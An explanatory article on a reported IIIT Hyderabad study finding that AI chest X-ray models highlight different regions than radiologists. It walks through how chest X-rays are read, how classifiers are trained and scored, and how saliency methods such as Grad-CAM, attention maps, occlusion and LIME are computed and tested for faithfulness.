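# The IIIT Hyderabad study on overreliance on AI in chest X-ray reading

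## What the IIIT Hyderabad study tested and found

The IIIT Hyderabad study, from October 2026, examined how four artificial intelligence (AI) models read chest X-rays. It comes from the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, an Indian research university. The study reported that the models highlighted different regions of the X-rays than radiologists did, and that the models were less accurate without extra diagnostic data. It reached the public as a warning against overreliance on AI, which means accepting AI advice when it is wrong.

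In work of this kind, the highlighted regions are usually shown as a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the parts of an image that a method identifies as important to a model's answer. The argument from the findings to the warning is roughly that a model whose answer comes from the wrong part of the image may be right by luck and fail on the next patient. If its accuracy depends on data that a clinic does not always have, it will do worse in practice than in the test. A doctor who accepts its answers unchecked will pass the errors on. Each step is open to doubt. A heat map is calculated and can misrepresent the model, radiologists differ about where to look, and both people and models tend to do worse with less evidence.

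Searches of news sites, preprint servers and the open web up to early December 2026 found neither the paper nor a full press account of it. It is therefore unclear which four models the study used, where the X-rays came from, how many radiologists took part and how far accuracy fell. The meaning of "extra diagnostic data" is also unclear, and probably matters more than the other missing details.

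### What a chest X-ray shows

A chest X-ray machine sends a brief pulse of X-rays through the body onto a detector, and the image records how much got through at each point. Air stops almost none of the X-rays, so healthy lungs look dark. Bone stops many of them and looks white, while the heart, blood vessels and any fluid fall somewhere in between. Because the image flattens the whole depth of the chest, a rib, a vessel and a tumour that sit one behind the other overlap, and the heart and diaphragm obscure parts of the lung.

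The chest X-ray is the first-line imaging test for acute lung disease, according to *GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), a study of experts' eye movements from Georgia Tech and Emory University. Doctors use the severity that a radiologist reads from the X-ray directly in decisions about triage and treatment. But the X-ray alone is often not enough for a diagnosis. For example, pneumonia can come from bacteria, viruses or fungi, and each needs a different treatment. Doctors distinguish between these causes by using the X-ray together with laboratory tests, as IIIT Hyderabad professor Jayanthi Sivaswamy explains in *AI in Medical Imaging*.

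Radiologists look for very different kinds of findings on a chest X-ray. An opacity is a patch of lung that looks whiter than it should because pus, fluid or a growth has replaced the air. A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. In an upright patient, it sinks to the bottom and fills in the sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs. In a pneumothorax, air has escaped into that same space and the lung has partly collapsed, often leaving only a thin line near the edge of the chest with nothing but black beyond it. Radiologists identify cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, by comparing the width of the heart with the width of the chest. An outline of the heart therefore marks where the finding is but leaves out the chest width, which is half of the comparison. This is a problem for any study that treats the outline as the correct place for a model to highlight.

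The direction of the beam matters too. A patient who can stand usually faces the detector, and the X-rays pass from back to front. Patients too ill to stand are often imaged in bed, from front to back, which makes the heart look larger because it lies further from the detector. The share of each view varies widely between hospitals. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) compared three collections and found that back-to-front views made up 61.6 percent of the images from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, 16.3 percent of those from Stanford Hospital, and all of those from two Vietnamese hospitals. Because the view is correlated with how sick the patient is, a model can raise its score by detecting the view instead of the disease. Researchers call a feature a shortcut when it is correlated with a disease in the training data but is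 not a sign of it.

### How radiologists read one

Radiologists learn where to look during training. Cardiff University's *Knowing where to look*, a news release on an AI model that predicts radiologists' gaze, mentions specific "review areas" that a reader should always check. Typical examples are the places where disease is easiest to miss, such as the tops of the lungs and the region behind the heart. Trained readers also bring a list of candidate diseases to the image, and *Interpreting Radiologist's Intention from Eye Movements in Chest X-ray Diagnosis* (2025) describes them as working through that mental checklist with their eyes.

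For *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), five radiologists each read and described the same 41 frontal X-rays while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers divided each image into a grid of sixteen equal patches and added up the time spent looking at each. When assessing lung opacity, the radiologists looked over both lungs. For pneumothorax, they concentrated on the tops and outer edges of the lungs, where escaped air tends to collect. According to *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026), tuberculosis typically appears in the top and back of the upper lobes and the highest part of the lower lobes.

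Radiologists look at X-rays in loosely similar ways. The gaze paths of the five radiologists in *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* had a correlation of 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically, where 1 would mean they moved in step and 0 that their movements were unrelated. Kittisut and colleagues measured overlap more directly, using recordings of five board-certified radiologists and three still in training. Each had read the same 80 X-rays up to nine times over about three months. When these experts read without AI help, each attended to an average of 20.6 percent of the image. The overlap between two experts was 0.411, measured as intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover.

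If two experts each attend to 20.6 percent of an image and their IoU is 0.411, the area they share is about 12 percent of the image. Each also attends to another 8 or 9 percent that the other passed over, even though both are reading the same image for the same purpose. A model that scored 0.411 against one of them would agree with that expert as well as a colleague does, although a score well below one half looks like failure.

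What a mismatch means depends on how a study records the radiologists' regions. These are usually called reference regions, the areas that radiologists marked, or looked at, as the site of a finding. An outline encloses only the abnormality, while a gaze recording also includes every place the radiologist checked and found normal, and can include an abnormality that went unnoticed. Kittisut and colleagues point to older eye-tracking work by Kundel on lung nodules, which separated failures of search from failures of recognition, where the reader looks at the nodule but still misses it. The same heat map could get quite different scores when compared with outlines and with gaze, so the interpretation of the October study's first finding depends on which of the two its radiologists supplied.

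Radiologists also have information that is not in the image. They normally know the reason for the referral and often have earlier images of the same patient to compare. Sivaswamy says that medical diagnosis in general draws on several kinds of evidence, whereas most AI models have relied on an image alone.

### How a model learns from labelled images

A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A neural network passes those numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition to produce a score between 0 and 1 for each finding on its list, say 0.85 for pleural effusion and 0.03 for pneumothorax. The multipliers, called weights, give useless scores at first. Training adjusts them so that the scores better match the answers people have already supplied for a set of examples.

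The correction works through a quantity named the loss, which is large when the score is far from the label. For a single finding with label y (1 if present, 0 if absent) and score p, the standard choice is

loss = −[y · log(p) + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)].

If the patient has an effusion, y is 1. A score of 0.9 then gives a loss of about 0.11, while a score of 0.1 gives about 2.30, roughly twenty times as much. The training program calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to the next batch of images. After many thousands of steps, the scores match the labels fairly well.

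That formula doesn't include location. The label records only that the X-ray shows an effusion, and the model can reduce the loss by using any pixels that help predict the label, whether they lie at the base of the lung or in a corner of the film where one hospital prints its name. Researchers have to add information about location themselves. Kittisut and colleagues did so by blacking out the parts of their training X-rays that the experts had not looked at, so the network could use only the rest. Without some such measure, there is no particular reason to expect a model to use the same regions as a radiologist, so the first finding from Hyderabad is less odd than it may sound.

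Collections of labelled X-rays are small compared with the collections of everyday photographs on the internet, so researchers build most medical models by adapting a network that has already learned to sort photographs into categories. Kittisut and colleagues began with seven networks trained on ImageNet, a large public set of such photographs. In the last stage, they trained only a new final part of each network, which sorted X-rays into four grades of lung disease from normal to severe, and kept the rest fixed.

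Labeling X-rays by hand is slow and expensive, so for big collections researchers often let a program extract the labels from radiologists' existing reports. The 21,834 NIH test images in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* were labeled this way. Panels of three or five radiologists agreed on the labels for the 720 images from Stanford and the 3,000 from Vietnam. The Emory images in *GazeRIB* are labeled with the median grade from three or eight readers, who came within one step of each other on a four-step scale in only 77 percent of cases.

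*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) measured how well labels from different sources agree, using kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Annotators who looked at the same images agreed poorly on most of the four findings studied; the highest kappa was 0.62, for pleural effusion. The researchers then combined the annotators' labels and compared them with labels from the "impression", the summary at the end of the radiologist's report. The kappas for the four findings were 0.06, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.35. Part of this disagreement probably doesn't reflect error, since radiologists leave out of the summary what the referring doctor already knows. But a model's accuracy is its rate of agreement with the labels its testers chose, so when the sources agree this little, the choice of labels could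 change the measured accuracy a lot.

After training, researchers test the model on new images. The easier test uses patients held back from the same hospital. The harder test, called external validation, uses patients from a hospital the model was not trained on, where the machines, patients and mix of views are all different and shortcuts tend to stop working.

### Image classifiers and multimodal models

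The network described so far is an image classifier, which takes in pixels and outputs scores. A multimodal model takes an image together with other data, such as clinical history or report text. It usually has a separate encoder for each kind of input. The image encoder turns the X-ray into a long list of numbers, and the text encoder does the same for the words. A later stage converts these lists to a common form and combines them to produce the model's answer. In many recent systems, this stage is a language model and the answer is a written report.

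Models can use many kinds of data besides the X-ray itself. In *Eyes on the Image*, Riju, Joy and colleagues (2025) at BRAC University in Bangladesh built a model that combines patches of the X-ray with boxes around regions of interest, transcribed speech and the points where radiologists' eyes came to rest. They made every component easy to switch off so that others could run ablations, which remove one input or part of a system to measure how much the result depended on it. The second Hyderabad finding also compares accuracy with and without some of the data.

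Some models need additional information every time they answer, while others use it only during training. Sivaswamy describes an earlier IIIT Hyderabad project that used written reports to train a model to detect pneumothorax on X-rays. The finished model outlined the collapsed region as a visual explanation of its answer. Taking the reports away from such a system would mean retraining it without them. But a model that reads the patient's history alongside the image can lose that history just because someone leaves the field blank, which happens often in hospitals.

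Another of the institute's projects, on the skin cancer melanoma, added information instead of removing it. Doctors assessing a mark for melanoma consider its appearance alongside the patient's other marks, its position on the body, the patient's sex and how common the disease is. The model first analysed the mark, then brought in the information about the patient and the population, and its designers could show how the answer changed with each addition. In that setting, such changes are a sign that the model is working as intended, so a change in the answer when information is removed is not necessarily a defect.

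### Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Accuracy fell, but it is the least informative of the common measures. The counts below are invented. They describe a model that has checked 1,000 X-rays for pneumothorax, which 100 of the patients have.

| | Pneumothorax present | Pneumothorax absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Model does not flag it | 20 | 810 | 830 |
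| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 80 plus 810 out of 1,000, or 89 percent. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease that the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of healthy patients that it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90 percent. A doctor using the model may care most about how often its flags are right. Of the 170 patients it flags, only 80 have a pneumothorax, so slightly more than half of its flags are wrong, even though its accuracy is 89 percent.

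A program that never flagged anybody would be right about all 900 healthy patients and score 90 percent, beating the model while finding no disease. Real collections can be just as unbalanced in the other direction. Only 278 of the 2,897 Emory X-rays in *GazeRIB* were normal, so a program that called every one abnormal would be right 90.4 percent of the time. The same program would score 72.3 percent on one of the outside collections that Kittisut and colleagues used for testing, because that share of the cases was abnormal. An accuracy figure means little unless the reader also knows what a program would score by giving every patient in the same group the most common answer.

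Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model has got worse by missing more cases or by raising more false alarms. Suppose the model in the table loses some of its input and its accuracy drops from 89 to 85 percent, which is 40 more wrong answers. If all 40 are missed cases, sensitivity falls from 80 to 40 percent and the model has become dangerous. If all 40 are false alarms, specificity falls from 90 to about 86 percent, and the main effect is to take up more of radiologists' time.

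Sensitivity and specificity both depend on a threshold. The model produces a score, and someone has to choose how high it must be to flag a patient. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

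For a very small test, the AUC can be found by counting. Suppose two diseased patients score 0.8 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a diseased patient with a healthy one. The patient at 0.8 outranks all three healthy patients, and the patient at 0.4 outranks two of them, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.83. Adding more healthy patients with similar scores would barely change the AUC, but accuracy depends on the mix of patients. The accuracy of the model in the table would fall from 89 to 85 percent if half of the patients had the disease, even though the model was the same. The AUC's weakness is that it measures only the ranking. A model can rank patients well at a new hospital and still flag far too many of them because the old threshold no longer fits.

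### The two findings beside the institute's earlier work

IIIT Hyderabad had run into the first problem before. Sivaswamy recalls that during the COVID-19 pandemic, numerous papers reported very high accuracy in detecting COVID pneumonia from chest X-rays. When the institute's own group checked which part of the image led to a positive answer, in many cases it was a region outside the lungs. Pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so those answers probably had no sound basis. The group then designed a model that had to learn from the right anatomy. To test it, the researchers altered the outer parts of both lungs in the image, where COVID pneumonia typically appears, and the model's answer changed. This is better evidence of what a model uses than a heat map of the regions it appears to use. The article gives no figures for either result, so the report cannot say how common the fault was.

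The phrase "different regions than radiologists" could describe anything from a slightly odd highlight to one that disqualifies a model. A highlight outside the body would be grounds for rejecting the model, while one that overlaps the radiologist's region by 40 percent might be as good as a colleague's. Some mismatch is normal. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, the hottest point of the heat map fell inside the radiologists' region for 57.5 percent of findings with one model and 38.1 percent with another, compared with 88.8 percent for radiologists asked to mark a single point. Mismatch is not inevitable, though. *Seeing Like Radiologists* reports that a model trained with the help of gaze data predicts heat maps that line up with radiologists' gaze.

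A close match between the heat maps and the radiologists would not have shown that the four models were reliable, either. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, note that hospital teams increasingly inspect heat maps before they put a chest X-ray model into use, and that a plausible heat map can accompany a wrong answer. If hospitals do decide this way, a study showing that heat maps and radiologists differ is useful to them whatever the cause, because their teams then know to check a heat map before treating it as a reason to trust the model's answer.

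The meaning of the second finding depends almost entirely on what the researchers removed. Radiology reports often state the diagnosis outright, so if the researchers removed the report, a fall in accuracy would mainly show that the earlier figure was too high. A radiologist would also do worse without the patient's symptoms or laboratory results, so if those were removed, the useful comparison is between the model's drop in accuracy and the radiologist's. A fall after removing something unrelated to the disease would be the most worrying, because it would suggest that the model had relied on a shortcut.

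The warning is about doctors, but both reported findings describe what models do when nobody is acting on their advice. Concern about deployment had already come up in and around the institute. Deccan Chronicle's *India Needs Medical Datasets To Exploit GenAI in Diagnostics* discussed an article by S. Bapi Raju, another professor there, on AI that writes radiology reports, and covered both the technology's promise and experts' calls for Indian data and responsible deployment. American regulators had the same concern much earlier. According to Sivaswamy, when they first approved an automated reader for breast cancer screening, in 1998, they approved it as a second reader. The radiologist had to study the mammogram and record a decision before seeing the machine's result, and could then revise the decision.

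A result in *GazeRIB* may help explain why the order might matter. The experts' gaze covered 20.6 percent of an X-ray when they read unaided, but only 10.3 percent in the sessions where they had AI assistance. Kittisut and colleagues report this in passing, as a check on their method, and it is weak evidence about reliance. The experts saw the same 80 images repeatedly, so familiarity may account for some of the difference. The AI may also have led them to the right spot sooner, or they may have stopped searching once it had given them something to look at.

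## How an AI model's heat map is computed

To get highlighted regions from a classifier that outputs only scores, researchers apply a saliency method, which is any procedure that produces a heat map from a trained model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts these methods into four families and describes at least ten methods in one family alone. Two methods can mark different parts of the same X-ray for the same model, so the meaning of the Hyderabad finding depends partly on which method the researchers used, and that remains unknown.

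### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a common choice in radiology. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed it for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter responds to a particular pattern, and the network records the strength of that response at each position in a grid called a feature map. The last convolutional layer usually has hundreds of these maps. Selvaraju and colleagues chose that layer because its filters respond to whole parts of objects and its maps still preserve position, which later layers lose.

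The method takes one finding at a time. The software runs the X-ray through the network to get the finding's score, y, and then calculates a gradient for every cell of every feature map, which is the rate at which y would change if the number in that cell rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over feature map k gives that map's weight:

α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

Here A_k(i, j) is the number in row i and column j of map k, and Z is the number of cells. The heat map H is the positive part of the weighted sum of the feature maps:

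H = max(0, Σ_k α_k · A_k)

Suppose a tiny network has two feature maps, [[1, 0], [0, 2]] with weight 0.5 and [[0, 3], [1, 0]] with weight −0.2. The weighted sum is [[0.5, −0.6], [−0.2, 1]]. Setting the negative values to zero gives [[0.5, 0], [0, 1]], so the heat map is brightest at the bottom right and fainter at the top left.

The cut discards the −0.6 at the top right, which was larger in size than the 0.5 it kept. That cell counted against the finding, but in the heat map it now looks the same as a cell with no effect. Selvaraju and colleagues made the cut because negative areas in everyday photographs probably belong to other objects, and without it the maps sometimes highlighted more than the object in question. In a chest X-ray, evidence against a disease is part of the reading. A radiologist will check the corner at the base of the lung, because a sharp corner counts against an effusion.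 A model could also use a sharp corner as evidence against an effusion, but Grad-CAM would leave it blank.

Averaging the gradients also loses information about where they occur. The first map's weight of 0.5 could come from gradients of 0 in three cells and 2 at the bottom right. Grad-CAM would still give the top left cell 0.5, although a small change there would not affect the score. HiResCAM instead multiplies each cell by its own gradient, which in this example would give the top left cell 0 and the bottom right cell 4. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared HiResCAM with other methods on breast MRI scans.

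The grid then has to cover the whole image. Selvaraju and colleagues used networks with a grid of 14 by 14 cells. On an X-ray 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, or 2.5 centimetres across if the image shows a 35-centimetre width of the patient. Software usually enlarges the grid by bilinear interpolation, which gives each new pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. The centre of the enlarged 2 by 2 map gets the average of all four cells, 0.375, a value that none of them had. Colour therefore spreads into areas where the original grid was zero. The thin line of a pneumothorax is far narrower than one cell, so a Grad-CAM map can at best put a broad patch of colour over it.

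Most software also rescales the map so that its highest value gets the hottest colour. A model that gives pneumothorax a score of 0.03 can therefore still produce a pneumothorax map with a bright red spot.

Developers also have to choose which score to differentiate. They can use the score for disease alone or that score minus the score for no disease, and the two can give different maps. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, tried seven such scores while training a standard network on chest X-rays to keep its Grad-CAM maps inside the boxes radiologists drew. The maps differed markedly depending on the score.

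### Attention maps

Transformers, the networks behind language models and many recent image models, cut an image into square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, the network updates each token with a weighted mixture of information from the others. The weights in this mixture, called attention weights, add up to 1 for each token. The network already calculates them, so displaying them as a heat map takes almost no extra computation.

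The simplest attention map shows how much the token that produces the answer draws from each patch in the last layer. By then, each patch's token already contains information from other parts of the image. Attention rollout tries to correct for this by multiplying the attention weights through the layers. If 0.6 of the answer token's mixture comes from patch A, and 0.5 of patch A's mixture came from patch B in an earlier layer, rollout assigns B a weight of 0.3 through that route. Poolpol and colleagues note that rollout has no theoretical justification.

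Neither kind of map is specific to one finding. A model that scores both effusion and pneumothorax from one answer token would have a single attention map for both. The map also doesn't show whether information from a patch raised the score, lowered it or made no difference.

Researchers on language models argued about whether attention shows what a model relies on before this became an issue in radiology. According to *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026), a paper on detecting fake speech, Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that attention could change without changing a model's predictions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter refined the claim the same year without overturning it. In the paper's experiments, the attention weights tracked what the detector relied on for one type of attack, with a correlation of 0.62. For another type, the correlation was −0.28, which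 was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Occlusion and LIME

Occlusion is the most direct method. The software covers one patch of the image, runs the model again and records how far the score falls. If covering the left base of the lung takes the effusion score from 0.85 to 0.40, that patch gets a value of 0.45. Repeating this for every patch gives a heat map. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) divided each chest X-ray into 256 patches, so they had to run the model 256 times per image. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM gave very similar maps for photographs with a small fraction of the computation.

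Covering one patch at a time fails when the image contains the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient has fluid on both sides of the chest, and either side alone is enough for a score of 0.9. Covering just one side leaves the score at 0.9, so occlusion gives both sides an importance of zero.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) handles this case better because it hides several areas at once. It divides the image into segments of similar pixels, makes many copies with random segments hidden and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the score by adding a fixed contribution for each visible segment. With two segments, the scores for the patient above are 0.9 if both are visible, 0.9 if only one is, and perhaps 0.1 if neither is. If all four cases count equally, the best-fitting contribution is 0.4 for each side. The formula is only an approximation,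 and the result can change depending on how the software draws the segments and which ones it randomly hides.

Both methods share a weakness. An X-ray with a grey square over the lung is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the square hides the evidence or because it disrupts the model.

### Asking the model

A user can ask a vision-language model, a multimodal model that replies in text, where the finding is. The reply may be a phrase such as "left lower lobe" or the coordinates of a box. The model generates this reply as a new answer, in the same way as the rest of its text, even though it seems like a natural explanation of the finding. A model trained on many radiology reports could name the usual place for an effusion without having used that part of this X-ray.

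| Method | Question it addresses | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Which areas of the feature maps push up the score for this finding? | Access to the network's internals |
| Attention map | From which patches does the network gather information? | Access to the network's internals |
| Occlusion | How far does the score fall when one area is hidden? | Many runs of the model |
| LIME | How much does each segment add to the score when others are hidden at random? | Many runs of the model |
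| Prompted box or text | What location does the model give when asked for one? | One more prompt |

If a company lets people query its model but keeps the weights private, outside researchers cannot compute Grad-CAM or attention maps for it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heat map is plausible if it looks sensible to a doctor, and faithful if it reflects what the model used. A map can be one without the other. If a model detects pneumonia from the hospital's name in the corner of the film, a faithful map will mark the corner, which makes no sense to a doctor. A map that marks the lungs instead will seem plausible but mislead people who rely on it. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, makes the same point about mammograms, where a map can mark the tumour while the classifier relies on something else.

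Doctors can judge plausibility by eye, but testing faithfulness requires an experiment. In a deletion test, researchers hide the parts of the X-ray that the map marks as hottest, then the next hottest, and record the model's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should drop quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the hottest parts first.

The results depend heavily on how researchers hide a patch. When Poolpol and colleagues painted patches black, the model's average confidence over the deletion test, where lower is better, was 0.347 with Grad-CAM's ordering and 0.355 with a random one, so Grad-CAM was hardly better than chance. When they removed the patches from the transformer's calculations instead, the same maps had a clear advantage, with 0.336 against 0.512 for the random ordering. They consider removal sounder because black squares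 make the image very different from those the model was trained on. Their model was right on only 57 percent of test scans, and the ranking of methods might differ with a stronger one.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, measured location and faithfulness separately. They trained a network to classify brain tumours on MRI scans, then trained another with an extra term that favoured Grad-CAM maps that stayed consistent when the image was flipped or cropped. The hit rate, the share of cases in which the map's highest point falls inside the region radiologists marked, rose from 27 to 36 percent. Faithfulness did not consistently improve, so the hit rate alone would have suggested a better explanation than the other tests supported. The insertion test improved from 0.73 to 0.78, the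 deletion test got worse, from 0.36 to 0.41, and a further test stayed at 0.57.

For pituitary tumours, both networks were right more than 94 percent of the time, but their heat maps had hit rates below 13 percent. Earlier work had shown that tumour type in this collection can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour. The maps may therefore have correctly shown that the networks were using the wrong evidence, though Akter and colleagues say their results don't settle this.

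Some evidence supports heat maps. Jaheen tested Grad-CAM, occlusion and a method called integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. In 94 to 99 percent of mammogram views, removing the most highlighted pixels lowered the classifier's score more than removing the least highlighted ones, though this is an easy test to pass.

Attention maps did much worse on chest X-rays. Sadanandan and Behzadan compared the attention of vision-language models with occlusion maps of the same images. For the basic version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, the correlation was −0.098, so the patches with more attention tended, very slightly, to matter less. On another collection of images it was 0.061. LLaVA-RAD had a correlation of 0.137, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1 percent of the time, so it hardly used the image and a map had little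 to explain. Occlusion is an imperfect standard for the reasons above, but the correlations were so close to zero that a doctor could probably learn little from these attention maps about why a model gave its answer.

### Tests that randomise the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported the best-known test of saliency methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They reasoned that a map meant to explain what a model has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back, and recomputed the map at each stage. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the examples, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

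Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image without a trained model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks of the network had been randomized, but the signs of the map's values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, were scrambled almost immediately.

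Yona and Greenfeld's *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later weakened the verdict on the methods that failed. The original test images mostly showed a single object. A random network may respond to that object because nothing else is there, so a good method could mark it for both the random and the trained network. Yona and Greenfeld made new images by placing two photographs together, for example an espresso and a baboon, with only one deciding the label. Guided backpropagation now marked the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the random one, so it passed.

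Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that guided backpropagation did better than several gradient methods in occlusion tests of faithfulness, although it did poorly in the randomisation test. They gave two reasons for the conflict. The first is that the randomisation test gives higher scores to maps that change more, so a map of pure noise scores well because it changes completely every time. The second is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers don't respond to a patch of plain background, a faithful map should leave that patch blank both before and after randomisation.

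Neither reply disputes that a useful map has to depend on the model, but they show that the test cannot rank methods and that a pass means little by itself. Grad-CAM's pass in 2018 showed that its maps respond to what the network has learned, but not that they mark the evidence behind a particular answer.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) controlled what the model could learn. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and added a translucent watermark to some of the photographs. In one version of the training set, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had the watermark, so it helped to tell them apart. In another, half of each had it, so it didn't help, and in a third no photographs had it. The networks trained on the first version did use the watermark, as shown by a drop in their AUC from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where it no longer indicated the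 animal.

The watermark stood out in the heat maps of all the networks, including those that had never seen a watermark in training. If heat maps could reveal shortcuts, it should have stood out mainly for the networks that had learned to use it. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than 45 percent of the variation in how strongly the maps marked it, while whether the network had learned to use it explained at most 3 percent. Chest X-rays contain many comparable features, such as metal side markers, tubes and wires, so a map that highlights a chest drain may be weaker evidence of a shortcut than it appears. Clark and colleagues tested five methods, including integrated gradients, but not Grad-CAM, whose coarse grid may respond differently to sharp edges.

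No heat map method has emerged as the safe choice. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compared 11 methods on everyday photographs and ten medical image collections, and found that the methods' ranking varied significantly with the type of network.

### When the model is right and the map is wrong

Most comparisons with radiologists cannot show whether the map or the model is at fault, because nobody knows which part of the image the model used. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, built a set of cases where this is largely known. They asked six vision-language models yes-or-no questions about findings on chest X-rays and kept only the correct answers. They then used an image-editing program to remove the finding from the region that experts had marked, and kept the case only if the model's answer flipped.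 Finally, they edited the rest of the image and kept the case only if the answer stayed the same. In the remaining cases, the model's answer depended on the experts' region, so a faithful map should have marked it.

The heat maps often marked a different area from the one the experts marked. The figures below are the average intersection over union (IoU) between each method's box and the experts' region, for direct answers to questions from three collections of X-rays.

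| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Attention rollout | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Occlusion | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Prompted box | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Some of the shortfall comes from turning a smooth map into a box, which requires a cut-off. When Xiong and colleagues tuned the cut-off for each model, occlusion's average rose from 0.20 to 0.26, still a poor match. Their own method hides whole anatomical regions, such as the left lung or the outline of the heart, and compares the effects. It scored 0.54, 0.15 and 0.33 on the same cases, so a better method can recover more of the evidence, although 0.15 is a poor result.

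These results don't justify dismissing every mismatch. Only 2.3 percent of questions passed all the filters for one general-purpose model, and 4.9 percent for a version of it with medical training. For most of the rest, the model was wrong or the edits did not show that its answer depended on the experts' region. Grad-CAM may also do better on the ordinary classifiers it was designed for. Even there the choice of method matters. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* describes a comparison of seven methods on chest X-ray classifiers in which Grad-CAM located disease better than the other six.

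A heat map that highlights the wrong place may reflect a fault in the method used to compute it, not in the model. Researchers can help determine which is at fault by editing the image, as IIIT Hyderabad's COVID-19 group did when it altered the outer parts of the lungs. If the model's answer changes when they edit the radiologists' region but not when they edit the highlighted one, the map is wrong. If the answer changes only when they edit the highlighted region, the model is relying on a different part of the X-ray than the radiologists.

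## How far AI heat maps agree with radiologists

The Hyderabad researchers reported that the models' highlighted regions differed from the radiologists'. Two regions drawn on the same X-ray almost never match exactly, so the size of the difference is what matters. To measure it, researchers need a record of where radiologists located the finding and a rule for comparing that record with the heat map. The choice of record or rule can change the result a lot.

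### Outlines, boxes and eye tracking

The most exact reference region is an outline that a radiologist traces around the finding, with every pixel inside counted as part of it. Tracing is slow, so many collections use boxes instead, which a radiologist can draw in a few seconds. A box nearly always includes some normal tissue, and it includes a lot when the finding is thin and slanting. For example, a strip of escaped air 14 centimetres long and 1 centimetre wide, lying at 45 degrees, needs a box almost 11 centimetres on each side. The strip fills only about an eighth of that box, so a heat map that matched the strip perfectly would have an IoU of about 0.12 with the box. A map that peaked in healthy lung elsewhere in the box would count as a hit.

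Eye tracking produces a different kind of region. A camera records where the reader's eyes come to rest, and software marks each point with a soft round spot that is brighter the longer the eyes stayed there. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) expected gaze to differ from heat maps, because readers also look at places that turn out to be normal, while heat maps should mark only the places that affect the model's answer.

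Eye trackers also require the radiologist to be in the room with the equipment. A cheaper substitute is to ask readers to drag a cursor over the areas they are considering, which anyone can do in a web browser. The cursor records what readers choose to point out but misses the quick glances in between.

### Intersection over union and hit rate

If the reference region is a square of 100 by 100 pixels and the heat map marks a square of the same size 50 pixels to the right, the squares share 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000. The IoU is 0.33, even though half of each square lies inside the other. The hit rate depends only on where the map's highest point is, which doesn't affect the IoU here. The case is a hit if that point is in the shared half and a miss otherwise.

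Real cases can be more extreme. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), one heat map for pleural effusion had an IoU of just 0.078 with the radiologists' outline but still scored a hit. In another example, the IoU was 0.682 but the point was a miss.

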